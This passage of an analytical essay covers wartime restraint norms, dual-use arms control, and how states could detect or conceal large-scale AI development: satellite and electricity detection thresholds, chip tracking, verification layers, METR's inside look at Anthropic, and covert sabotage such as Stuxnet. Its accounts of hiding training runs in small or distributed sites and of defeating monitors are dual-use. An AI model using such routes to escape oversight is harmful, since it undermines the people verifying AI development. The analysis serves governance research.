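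Poor accuracy eventually led the RAF to change its targets. If bomber crews could not find a factory at night, the RAF could either give up most of its attacks on Germany or choose targets too large to miss. In February 1942 a directive made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target of the bombing.

### Drones and the price of killing one person

Modern weapons are accurate enough to spare a city, but that accuracy also lets a state kill one person in a moving car. The norm against assassinating foreign opponents developed when such killings required an agent close to the victim.

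Assassination was once ordinary statecraft. Venice's official chronicles mention about 200 political assassinations between 1415 and 1525, according to Großklaus's *The Intertextuality of Global Norms* (2018). In 1516 Thomas More defended the practice as a way to spare ordinary people from war. Opinion changed in the seventeenth century. The Lieber Institute's *State Practice in Assassination*, drawing on a book by the political scientist Ward Thomas, reports that states came to condemn assassination as damaging to trust between sovereigns, contrary to a warrior's honour and a source of disorder.

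Thomas (2000) argues in *Norms and Security* that the prohibition also suited great powers, because it ruled out a method open to weak states and rebels while treating large-scale war and intervention as legitimate. Strong states gave up little by accepting it. Thomas thought that terrorism and guerrilla warfare might be weakening the norm a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Assassination never disappeared. In 1975 the US Senate's Church Committee described American involvement in plots against several foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro, and President Ford then banned assassination by executive order. In 1988 Israeli commandos shot the Palestinian leader Khalil al-Wazir at his home in Tunis. Such operations were difficult and risky, and a captured agent could prove who had sent him.

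An armed drone removes most of that risk to the attacker. It has no pilot to lose, it can watch a target for hours, and its operators may be thousands of miles away. In the model, this lower risk raises T even if the attacker gains no more from the victim's death than before. The United States began using drones to kill suspected terrorists outside conventional battlefields in 2002, and later did so hundreds of times in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia.

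Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?* (2026) argues that routine use and increasingly loose legal justifications have weakened the norm. Before September 2001 the United States criticised Israel for killing Palestinian activists. It then adopted the practice under the name "targeted killing" and stretched the law of self-defence to cover it. It killed an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani, in 2020, and by 2022 it justified killing al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, with little more than a statement that justice had been done. On this view, the open killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026 was the culmination of this erosion. As recently as 2005, Thomas took some comfort from the stigma still attached to the word "assassination".

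Großklaus agrees that the taboo has weakened but disputes the usual account that a sudden shock, either September 11 or the drone, ended it. In his view, the norm rested on a liberal objection to treacherous killing and on respect for sovereignty, and people have reinterpreted both over time. During the Cold War, governments increasingly discussed assassination only as a violation of sovereignty. More than a decade before the first drone strike, the UN Security Council passed a resolution on the Tunis killing by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. The resolution mentioned the assassination in its preamble, but the act it condemned was the aggression against Tunisia's sovereignty and territory.

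He also argues that drones do more to explain the growth of targeted killing than the change in the norm, because technology alone cannot account for why states, when he was writing, used it almost exclusively against terrorists. This part of his argument has held up less well, since Soleimani was a state official and Khamenei a head of state. But Khamenei's death does not show that cheap drones were responsible, because he died in a large, overt air campaign by two of the world's most capable militaries. Aspects of History's *Has 2026 Changed the World of Assassination?* points out that killings at this level still need an immense intelligence network, built over many years.

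The timing makes it hard to isolate the effect of drones. The United States first test-fired a missile from a Predator drone in early 2001, months before the September attacks gave it a strong new motive to use one. Drones probably made it easier to kill lightly protected people in places with weak air defences, and years of such strikes made later killings easier to defend. The norm against assassination now restrains the United States and Israel much less than it did, but many governments still denounce assassination when they are the victims, and the legal prohibition remains. Großklaus's view that states are contesting the norm's meaning fits this better than the claim that the norm is dead, though the contest has clearly favoured the states doing the killing.

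### Poison gas, the restraint that held

None of these changes undermined restraint on poison gas between Britain and Germany in the Second World War, although both had large stocks and expected gas attacks. Germany had also developed nerve agents that its enemies lacked. The two countries promised each other in 1939 not to use gas first, and neither used it against the other in battle. This restraint did not extend beyond combat, and Germany murdered people with poison gas in its extermination camps. Restraint also did not protect those who could not retaliate with gas. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China.

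Obeying the rule against gas did not expose a soldier to danger the way surfacing exposed a submarine. The rule was also clear, as Schelling observed, because "no gas" leaves nothing to interpret. Breaking it had military drawbacks, since gas shells took up space in supply lines, contaminated ground slowed the attacker's own advance, and gas masks reduced the effect on a prepared enemy. Each country could also have dropped gas on the other's cities.

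Accidents still happened. Polish troops used mustard gas while defending a bridge in September 1939 and killed several Germans, but the German command assumed that no senior Polish officer had ordered it. In December 1943 German aircraft raided the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs. The raid and the escaping gas killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers and sailors. The Allies tried to keep the cause secret, and when they no longer could, they prepared a statement that their policy was still not to use gas first.

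Legro also recounts that at Anzio a German shell hit an Allied depot and sent a cloud of gas towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart, who believed him, that the release was an accident. The story comes from a British wartime official's later account, so it is less reliable than the incidents in military records.

The contrast between gas and bombing also holds beyond this war. Morrow (2009) finds in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* that states generally followed the twentieth century's chemical weapons treaties, but limits on attacking civilians generally failed.

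### Military culture as a rival explanation

Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* offers a different explanation for all three wartime cases. Britain and Germany both wanted limits on submarines, bombing and gas when the war began, and Legro attributes the different outcomes largely to *organisational culture*, a military service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. A service that favours a forbidden method will prepare for it, treat enemy accidents as deliberate and press for permission to respond, while one that dislikes the method will hush up the same sort of accident.

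The 1994 article tests the cultural explanation on seven incidents or patterns of behaviour and compares it with three other theories. The first, Clausewitz's idea of friction, attributes escalation to the confusion of war. The second attributes it to fear of a surprise attack, and the third to a tendency to escalate in all military organisations. By Legro's summary, culture correctly predicts all seven outcomes, while the third theory correctly predicts three.

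This comparison leaves out the strongest competing explanation, that each government kept the limit when it expected to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. Legro discusses such calculations in places, but he does not score them alongside the three theories because, he argues, they make little sense as an explanation of accidental escalation. Separating the effect of culture from that of payoffs requires cases where the two explanations predict different things.

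The United States ordered its submarines to attack merchant ships on the first day of its war with Japan. The payoffs explain this easily, since Japan depended on shipping and the United States, already at war, no longer had to worry about drawing in a powerful neutral. Culture should have made Washington slow to order such attacks. Legro writes that the interwar US Navy, like Britain's, neglected the submarine despite its potential value against Japan.

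Britain's restraint with submarines is less informative. In December 1939 the submarine *Salmon* surfaced and ordered the German liner *Bremen* to stop, instead of torpedoing it, and a German aircraft then drove the submarine off. The submarine's captain said he considered himself bound by international law. This fits Legro's account of a navy that looked down on submarine attacks against trade. But Britain's surface fleet had already cleared most German merchant ships from the seas, so Britain had little to gain from breaking the rule.

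Culture explains the sinking of the *Athenia* better. Hitler had ordered restraint, the evening was clear, and U-30 was close enough to recognise a passenger liner. Legro blames training that taught crews to be aggressive and hardly mentioned distinguishing between targets. A German naval staff paper of 22 September 1939 suggested that captains could sink darkened ships near Britain if they recorded in their logs that they had mistaken them for warships. Dönitz and another officer later testified that the navy never issued such an order. In any case, a calculation of Germany's national interest cannot explain why a captain did what his government had forbidden.

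The two explanations are hard to separate in the case of bombing, because beliefs held in the 1920s helped determine the payoffs of 1940. After the fall of France, bombers were one of the few means Britain had of attacking Germany directly, so escalation made strategic sense. But Britain had those bombers because the RAF had spent twenty years building itself around them. Its first chief, Hugh Trenchard, had claimed that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the physical damage by 20 to 1. The German air force had given more thought to supporting the army, and Hitler also hoped for peace with Britain in the summer of 1940.

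The end of the war in Europe is the hardest test for explaining restraint on gas by payoffs alone. In the repeated game, restraint fails when a government has little future to protect. By early 1945 the Nazi government had almost none, yet it did not use gas on the battlefield. The German military was so anxious to avoid an incident that it gave chemical stocks priority for scarce transport. It also proposed telling the Allies where the stocks were, but Hitler refused. One historian whom Legro cites suggests that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks that his officers did not carry out.

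Cultural dislike of gas could explain German officers' reluctance to use it, and so could self-interest, because the officers expected to outlive the regime and might have had to answer to the victors. Both explanations depend on treating the German state as more than a single player.

Payoffs explain most of the broad pattern, including why restraint on submarine warfare collapsed in several navies with different traditions while restraint on gas held. Culture is more useful for explaining how a government interprets an ambiguous event. In the model, two states could observe the same accident and have different values of f because one has officers eager to call it an attack.

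### When civilian and military technology look alike

The wartime cases concern the use of weapons. Limits on building or possessing them face a further difficulty, because nearly every military technology also has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of a technology determine how serious this difficulty is.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look different, follow separate development paths and operate in different places, and on how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Hard-to-distinguish technology requires closer monitoring. *Integration* is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspecting a highly integrated technology is risky because an inspector checking one thing will learn about many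 others. In the transparency–security trade-off, distinguishability therefore affects how much transparency is needed, and integration affects how much that transparency endangers security.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range rockets after 1970) | Modest prospects, with limited inspections or none (warships, aircraft) |
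| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | Worst prospects (cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970) |

Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, and found 24. Because some changed character over time, they studied 29 episodes. They rated each for distinguishability and integration, then examined whether states reached agreements, what monitoring those agreements contained and why other negotiations failed. They judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

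Nuclear technology shows how the two features interact. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so outsiders have to inspect it to know which it is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspectors learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. States could therefore accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

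Vaynman and Volpe classify military drones as easy to distinguish from civilian ones until 2006. After that, cheap commercial models spread, military and civilian drones came to look alike, and attempts to limit drones produced no agreements. Drones may thus have made one kind of defection easier while themselves becoming harder to control.

The absence of contrary cases deserves some caution, since Vaynman and Volpe both rated the technologies and judged how well the results fitted. The theory can also accommodate fairly different outcomes in the middle categories. Vaynman and Volpe count both the failure to limit rockets before 1970 and the success in limiting nuclear technology as strong support, although both technologies were hard to distinguish and had low integration. In that category, the theory predicts what negotiators will argue about better than whether they will succeed.

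Vaynman and Volpe took one precaution against favouring their own theory. They explain in an online appendix that they left out components and general-purpose tools, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers. They would have classed most of these as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, so the absence of agreements on them would have looked like further support for the theory, even though states had little reason to want to limit them.

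The theory is about negotiated agreements, and a technology that suits one kind of limit may not suit another. Submarines are easy to recognise, and the naval powers counted them without inspectors, but this did not make surfacing safer. Chemical weapons are hard to distinguish from industrial chemicals, yet restraint on their use held because soldiers would usually know if the enemy had gassed them. For technologies in the worst category, including artificial intelligence, Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on capabilities to fail and recommend that governments instead agree on conduct whose effects others can see. They acknowledge that a rival could then respond only after the harm is done.

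### How satellites made restraint easier

Technology can also make a restraint easier to keep. The first American photographs from orbit arrived in August 1960. Within about a year, they had helped show that the "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles that many Americans feared, did not exist. In the model, reconnaissance satellites raised q by making a real build-up harder to hide, and lowered f by showing when a suspected build-up was not happening.

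By 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, but seeing a rocket was not enough to establish its purpose, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for spacecraft and missiles. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it therefore wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused.

The two kinds of rocket then became less alike. Space launchers became larger, kept using liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites, while missiles went into hardened underground silos. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts easily told them apart, and during that decade's strategic arms talks, the United States stopped demanding inspections.

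Coe and Vaynman credited satellites with making those agreements possible, while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the change in the rockets. Both were probably necessary. Better cameras could not have revealed the purpose of two identical launch pads, and a government that could see neither silos nor space centres would have gained little from the difference between them. The American–Soviet agreements of 1972 protected satellite monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its missiles from them.

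During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles that could carry several warheads. This created a new gap in monitoring, because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. The SALT II negotiators responded with a rule that if either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. The rule relied on flight tests because each side could monitor the other's tests but could not look inside its silos.

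## Can large-scale AI development be hidden?

The largest AI data centres are as conspicuous as power stations, but their exteriors reveal little about the work inside. To tell whether a rival was holding back from building more advanced AI, a state would need to know several things, each harder to observe than the last: where the data centres are, who uses them, what those users run, how capable the resulting models are, and how the methods for building them are progressing.

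### Finding the data centres

A large AI site needs a heavy power supply. Its chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so it also needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI data centres, searches satellite images for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or a factory.

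Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, the news or social media. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana. Local permits then supply details such as the number and power of the generators.

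The researchers estimate a site's capacity from its cooling. A statistical model converts the number and size of the fans into cooling capacity, and then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electricity that the computers can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server, gives the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI reckons that about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has also made larger errors. When it mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

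Satellite images also provide a check on owners' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied sites in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee, and found that official timelines and permits did not always match activity on the ground. It also found that the visual clues vary by country, since operators in hot places may put their substations indoors.

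On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Thirteen months earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) had listed 13 sites, all in the United States, which together had about 15 per cent of the world's capacity.

A rival government may be able to find compute that is missing from this database. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites, covers the United States most fully and leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. It may also miss sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute. An intelligence service can look for the missing sites with better satellites, intercepted communications and informants. The 46 per cent therefore measures what a private group can find from mostly public sources.

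### How detection fails as sites shrink

A site's size largely determines whether outsiders can recognise it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would give the same performance. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its small building. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive exterior.

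Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that. The evidence for the exact figure is thin because it comes from one automated image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better, but warn that if a state deliberately concealed its sites, nobody could rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

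Electricity records have the same weakness. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Lowering the detection threshold therefore gives investigators many more innocent sites to rule out, just as looking for smaller nuclear tests means ruling out more small earthquakes near a test site.

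Whether small sites matter depends on how much computing a forbidden project needs. Four of the proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a fixed number of operations. Two set the limit at 10²⁷, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. The number of chips needed to reach a limit C is

N = C ÷ (F × u × t),

where F is the peak speed of one chip, u is the share of that speed the training run achieves, and t is the time in seconds. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If u is 0.4 and the run lasts 100 days, the limits translate into the following sizes.

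| Limit on training (operations) | H100-equivalents needed to reach it in 100 days | Appearance of a single site that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 150,000 | Hard to conceal |
| 10²⁶ | 15,000 | Usually recognisable unless the owner hides it |
| 10²⁵ | 1,500 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁴ | 150 | Almost nothing distinctive |

A high limit on the scale of AI development is much easier to monitor from outside than a low one, but it permits more development. In future, developers may be able to spread a training run over many small sites, none of which would look unusual.

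### Counting chips at the source

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of hunting for secret data centres. Very few companies can make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the specialised packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would have to be so large and complex.

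Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its data to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If these chips are comparable to H100s, a million is several times the number needed to exceed even the highest proposed limit in 100 days. However, untraced chips may belong to small companies that nobody has written about, and nothing suggests that one owner holds them all.

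Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether to do so, because some of the changes that weaken monitoring are hard or impossible to reverse. Smuggled chips leave few sales records for investigators to follow. A government that expects a ban may stockpile chips, and may refuse to let inspectors count the ones at its military sites. A rival would find it hard to tell whether that government was preparing a breakout or only insuring itself against the rival's.

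### Who uses the chips, and for what

Even a complete map of data centres would not show who was using them. AI developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore estimates how much compute each developer uses separately from how much it owns. For example, Google rents some chips to Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models, although Google's own AI laboratory might otherwise use them.

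Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the best-resourced American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A government with authority over the owners of the rest could reassign some of it from other work to a frontier project. A rival watching by satellite would still see the same buildings drawing much the same power.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder still. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), training a large model uses a lot of power for a sustained period, but so do climate simulations and financial modelling. Software can identify AI training from records of chip and network activity with 95 per cent accuracy, but that figure comes from settings where the data centre's operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested how well the method works when users disguise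 what they are running.

Software that is 95 per cent accurate can also raise many false alarms. Suppose that one job in twenty is prohibited training and that the software misclassifies 5 per cent of prohibited jobs and 5 per cent of permitted ones. Half of the jobs it flagged would be permitted.

Even a monitor with full access would need to decide which work counts as forbidden. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a classification for limits on the compute that companies spend improving their models, and acknowledge that it can't be perfect because the boundaries are fuzzy. They would rather restrict some harmless research than let a company relabel forbidden work. The 2015 understanding on cyber-espionage also depended on the purpose of an act, but a monitor of AI development would at least have the company's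 own records.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log every computing job for auditors to check. They think determined cheating could defeat the basic version, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. That may be accurate enough to show that a company has cut its research by half, but not to rule out a single hidden training run, because 6 per cent of a million H100-equivalents over 100 days comes to about 4 × 10²⁶ operations on the earlier assumptions.

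### Compute as a weakening guide to capability

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had typically overestimated their training compute. These are reasons to doubt that more powerful models need more training compute, as proposals to limit it assume.

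Anthropic had corrected the same error earlier, in March 2025, when it contacted a writer to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025).

If Kaplan is right, a ban on training above 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A rival that trusted the outside estimates could have falsely accused Anthropic of violating the ban. In the model of restraint, such errors raise the false-alarm rate f.

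These figures also suggest that frontier training is close to the size at which detection becomes difficult. On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months. But developing a model requires compute for experiments as well as for the final run, and Kaplan still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A hidden site might therefore repeat a known training method long before it could support a whole research programme.

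Algorithmic progress will make AI development easier to hide. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A project that needs 15,000 chips today would need about 1,700 in two years at the lowest rate and about four at the highest.

The high estimates are probably exaggerated. Some rely on benchmark scores, which can rise because developers tune newer models to the tests or because test questions leak into the training data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so gains measured at the frontier may overstate what a small hidden cluster could do. Even so, at a factor of 3 a year, a project would shrink within two years from a size that satellites usually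 recognise to one that they often miss. Nuclear monitors face less of this difficulty because the size of a militarily useful explosion has not been shrinking so quickly.

Compute is an even poorer guide once a model exists. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while only a few can run it. Letting a model work longer on each problem can also improve its results without a new training run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and there is no known way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. A rival that discovers a forbidden training run after it has finished may therefore be unable to undo the violation.

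### Judging what a model can do

Outsiders can test released models, but the results are becoming less informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's figures for *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that companies use it to set common limits, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. But pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can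 do.

Pachocki wrote that publishing these figures also gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage, but a government might disagree if the competitor were a military rival.

A state that wanted to hide its progress could keep its best models to itself. Unreleased models already affect what outsiders can conclude about Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at the public Claude models could reasonably see a single jump in ability and otherwise steady progress, but that the acceleration is clear when the internal models are included.

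### METR's look inside Anthropic

Progress in research methods may be the hardest part of AI development to see from outside, since a new technique, unlike a data center, has no physical structure to observe. Anthropic let a small METR team study this progress from within, and the team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team had performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees.

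METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. A rival that monitored only Anthropic's data centres could have tracked its compute accurately and still missed the speed-up.

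The estimate is uncertain even with this access. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

Readers cannot check the assessment's strongest evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could accelerate other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. It added that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to make sense of it as a whole.

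METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So even with unusually good access, METR could not say for certain whether Anthropic had passed its own threshold. A foreign intelligence service might steal similar records, but it would find them at least as hard to interpret.

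### What verification could add

Inspectors could close some of these gaps if rivals agreed to let them in. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that a verifier must confirm both that declared uses of compute follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips over several months.

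| Layer | What it could reveal | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip has run | Insecure chips or untrusted suppliers |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Evasion, until engineers design stronger hardware |
| External sensors, such as power meters | Computing that the declared jobs do not account for | False declarations designed to survive spot checks |
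| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about, including a secret site | A small and loyal staff |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Secret sites and projects | Good secrecy; other states may also doubt the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that each of the six layers, once fully developed, could be enough on its own to verify compliance. For now, though, a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers. The three that depend on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how effective they would be. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to the six layers.

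One of the three tasks Scher and Thiergart examine is locating chips. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave the building. This needs no new technology, but it requires physical access. Alternatively, each chip could report its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip. Neither approach would find a chip that never entered the system.

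Scher and Thiergart suggest *compute accounting* to check that a known data centre is not carrying out a large training run. The operator declares how it has used its chips, and the verifier re-runs a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust, to show that too few chip-hours are left unexplained for a violation. This could expose a large false declaration but would miss a prohibited run small enough to fit within the unexplained chip-hours. The third task is to test a model's abilities, and the verifier must be sure that the model it tests is the one the other state uses. Secure hardware might confirm this, but it would not make the tests better at finding dangerous abilities.

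Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they describe need years of development, although states willing to accept inspectors could do without some of them. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are also the least mature. He cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into enough chips. Even in the shortest case, a total of five and a half years, progress at the lowest estimated rate would cut the compute needed for a given capability about 400-fold.

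Rivals practicing tacit restraint would have to do without most of the six layers, because only national intelligence is designed to work without the other side's consent. An occasional defector might also come forward. Otherwise, rivals would have to rely on satellite images and whatever each other's companies chose to publish.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better monitors may not solve the problem either. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare any training run above a set size and open it to monitoring. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilise its compute and which sites support military work. Daley adds that AI can worsen this transparency–security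 trade-off, because the same software that finds violations in the data can also find secrets.

Daley describes a feedback loop. A state that fears what a rival could infer from its data will supply less of it, which leaves the rival less certain that the state is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which worsen the original fear. He concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

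Better software makes agreement easier if it reduces the number of records a monitor needs by a larger factor than it increases the secrets revealed by each one. Suppose a monitor needs 100 records to be confident of compliance, and each reveals one unit of the inspected state's secrets, for a total of 100. Better software might let the monitor manage with 50 records. If it also lets the monitor extract three times as much secret information from each record, the total rises to 150. If the increase is only one and a half times, the total falls to 75 and agreement becomes easier. The inspected state also has to consider what a monitor could learn by applying future software to records it already has.

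Cold War reconnaissance satellites are a counterexample, since they made agreement easier, but they worked without the other side's cooperation. Daley's argument applies best to monitoring that needs internal records, which includes most ways of finding out what an AI data centre is doing. The loop he predicts is plausible but has not yet been properly tested, because no such agreement exists.

Better instruments cannot settle how much uncertainty a government should accept. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements. The same kind of dispute could arise over the size of hidden training run that a monitor must be able to detect, and opponents of an agreement could cite every imaginable way of cheating as proof that it would fail.

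Daley suggests designing monitors that reveal only whether a state is complying, and letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile government. He also wants both countries to start testing possible systems before they negotiate, to learn what each system can detect and what information it gives away. Similar work for the nuclear test ban took scientists two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of testing, with frequent revisions, and he accepts that training compute will not remain the right thing to monitor.

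## Covert sabotage of AI projects

A state that cannot verify what a rival is doing in its data centres may interfere with the work. Refraining from covert sabotage is itself a form of restraint, and it can break down too. Some strategists want states to threaten sabotage to enforce restraint on AI development. This conflicts with refraining from sabotage, because a state can make the threat believable only by preparing to carry it out.

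The absence of known attacks on AI projects would be weak evidence of restraint, since a successful attack might be mistaken for a fault. Older weapons programmes offer better evidence. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and American–Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. They add that such sabotage has typically happened in wartime. Stuxnet, the best-known attack on Iran's programme, took place in peacetime.

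### Stuxnet: damage that looked like breakdowns

Stuxnet was a malicious computer program that damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The centrifuges were an old design that often broke anyway, so extra failures did not immediately suggest an attack. According to a *New York Times* investigation of June 2012, Iranian managers blamed bad parts and incompetent engineers, and dismissed some of their staff.

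By early 2010 international inspectors had noticed Iran removing unusually large numbers of centrifuges. By one outside estimate, Iran lost about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 it had installed. The secret came out because the program spread to computers far from Natanz. A Belarusian security firm found it in June 2010, and researchers in several countries worked out its target over the following months. That November President Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

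The *Times* investigation, which relied on unnamed officials, attributed the program to the United States and Israel. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility. Stuxnet was secret at first and became implausibly deniable once outsiders had identified it.

Stuxnet had some success in slowing Iran's nuclear programme. Obama administration officials estimated that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, though sceptics pointed out that enrichment soon recovered. There is little sign that it deterred Iran. While Iranian managers thought they had an engineering problem, they had no reason to reconsider the programme, and they went on expanding it after they learned of the sabotage.

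### Did Stuxnet weaken restraint on attacking infrastructure?

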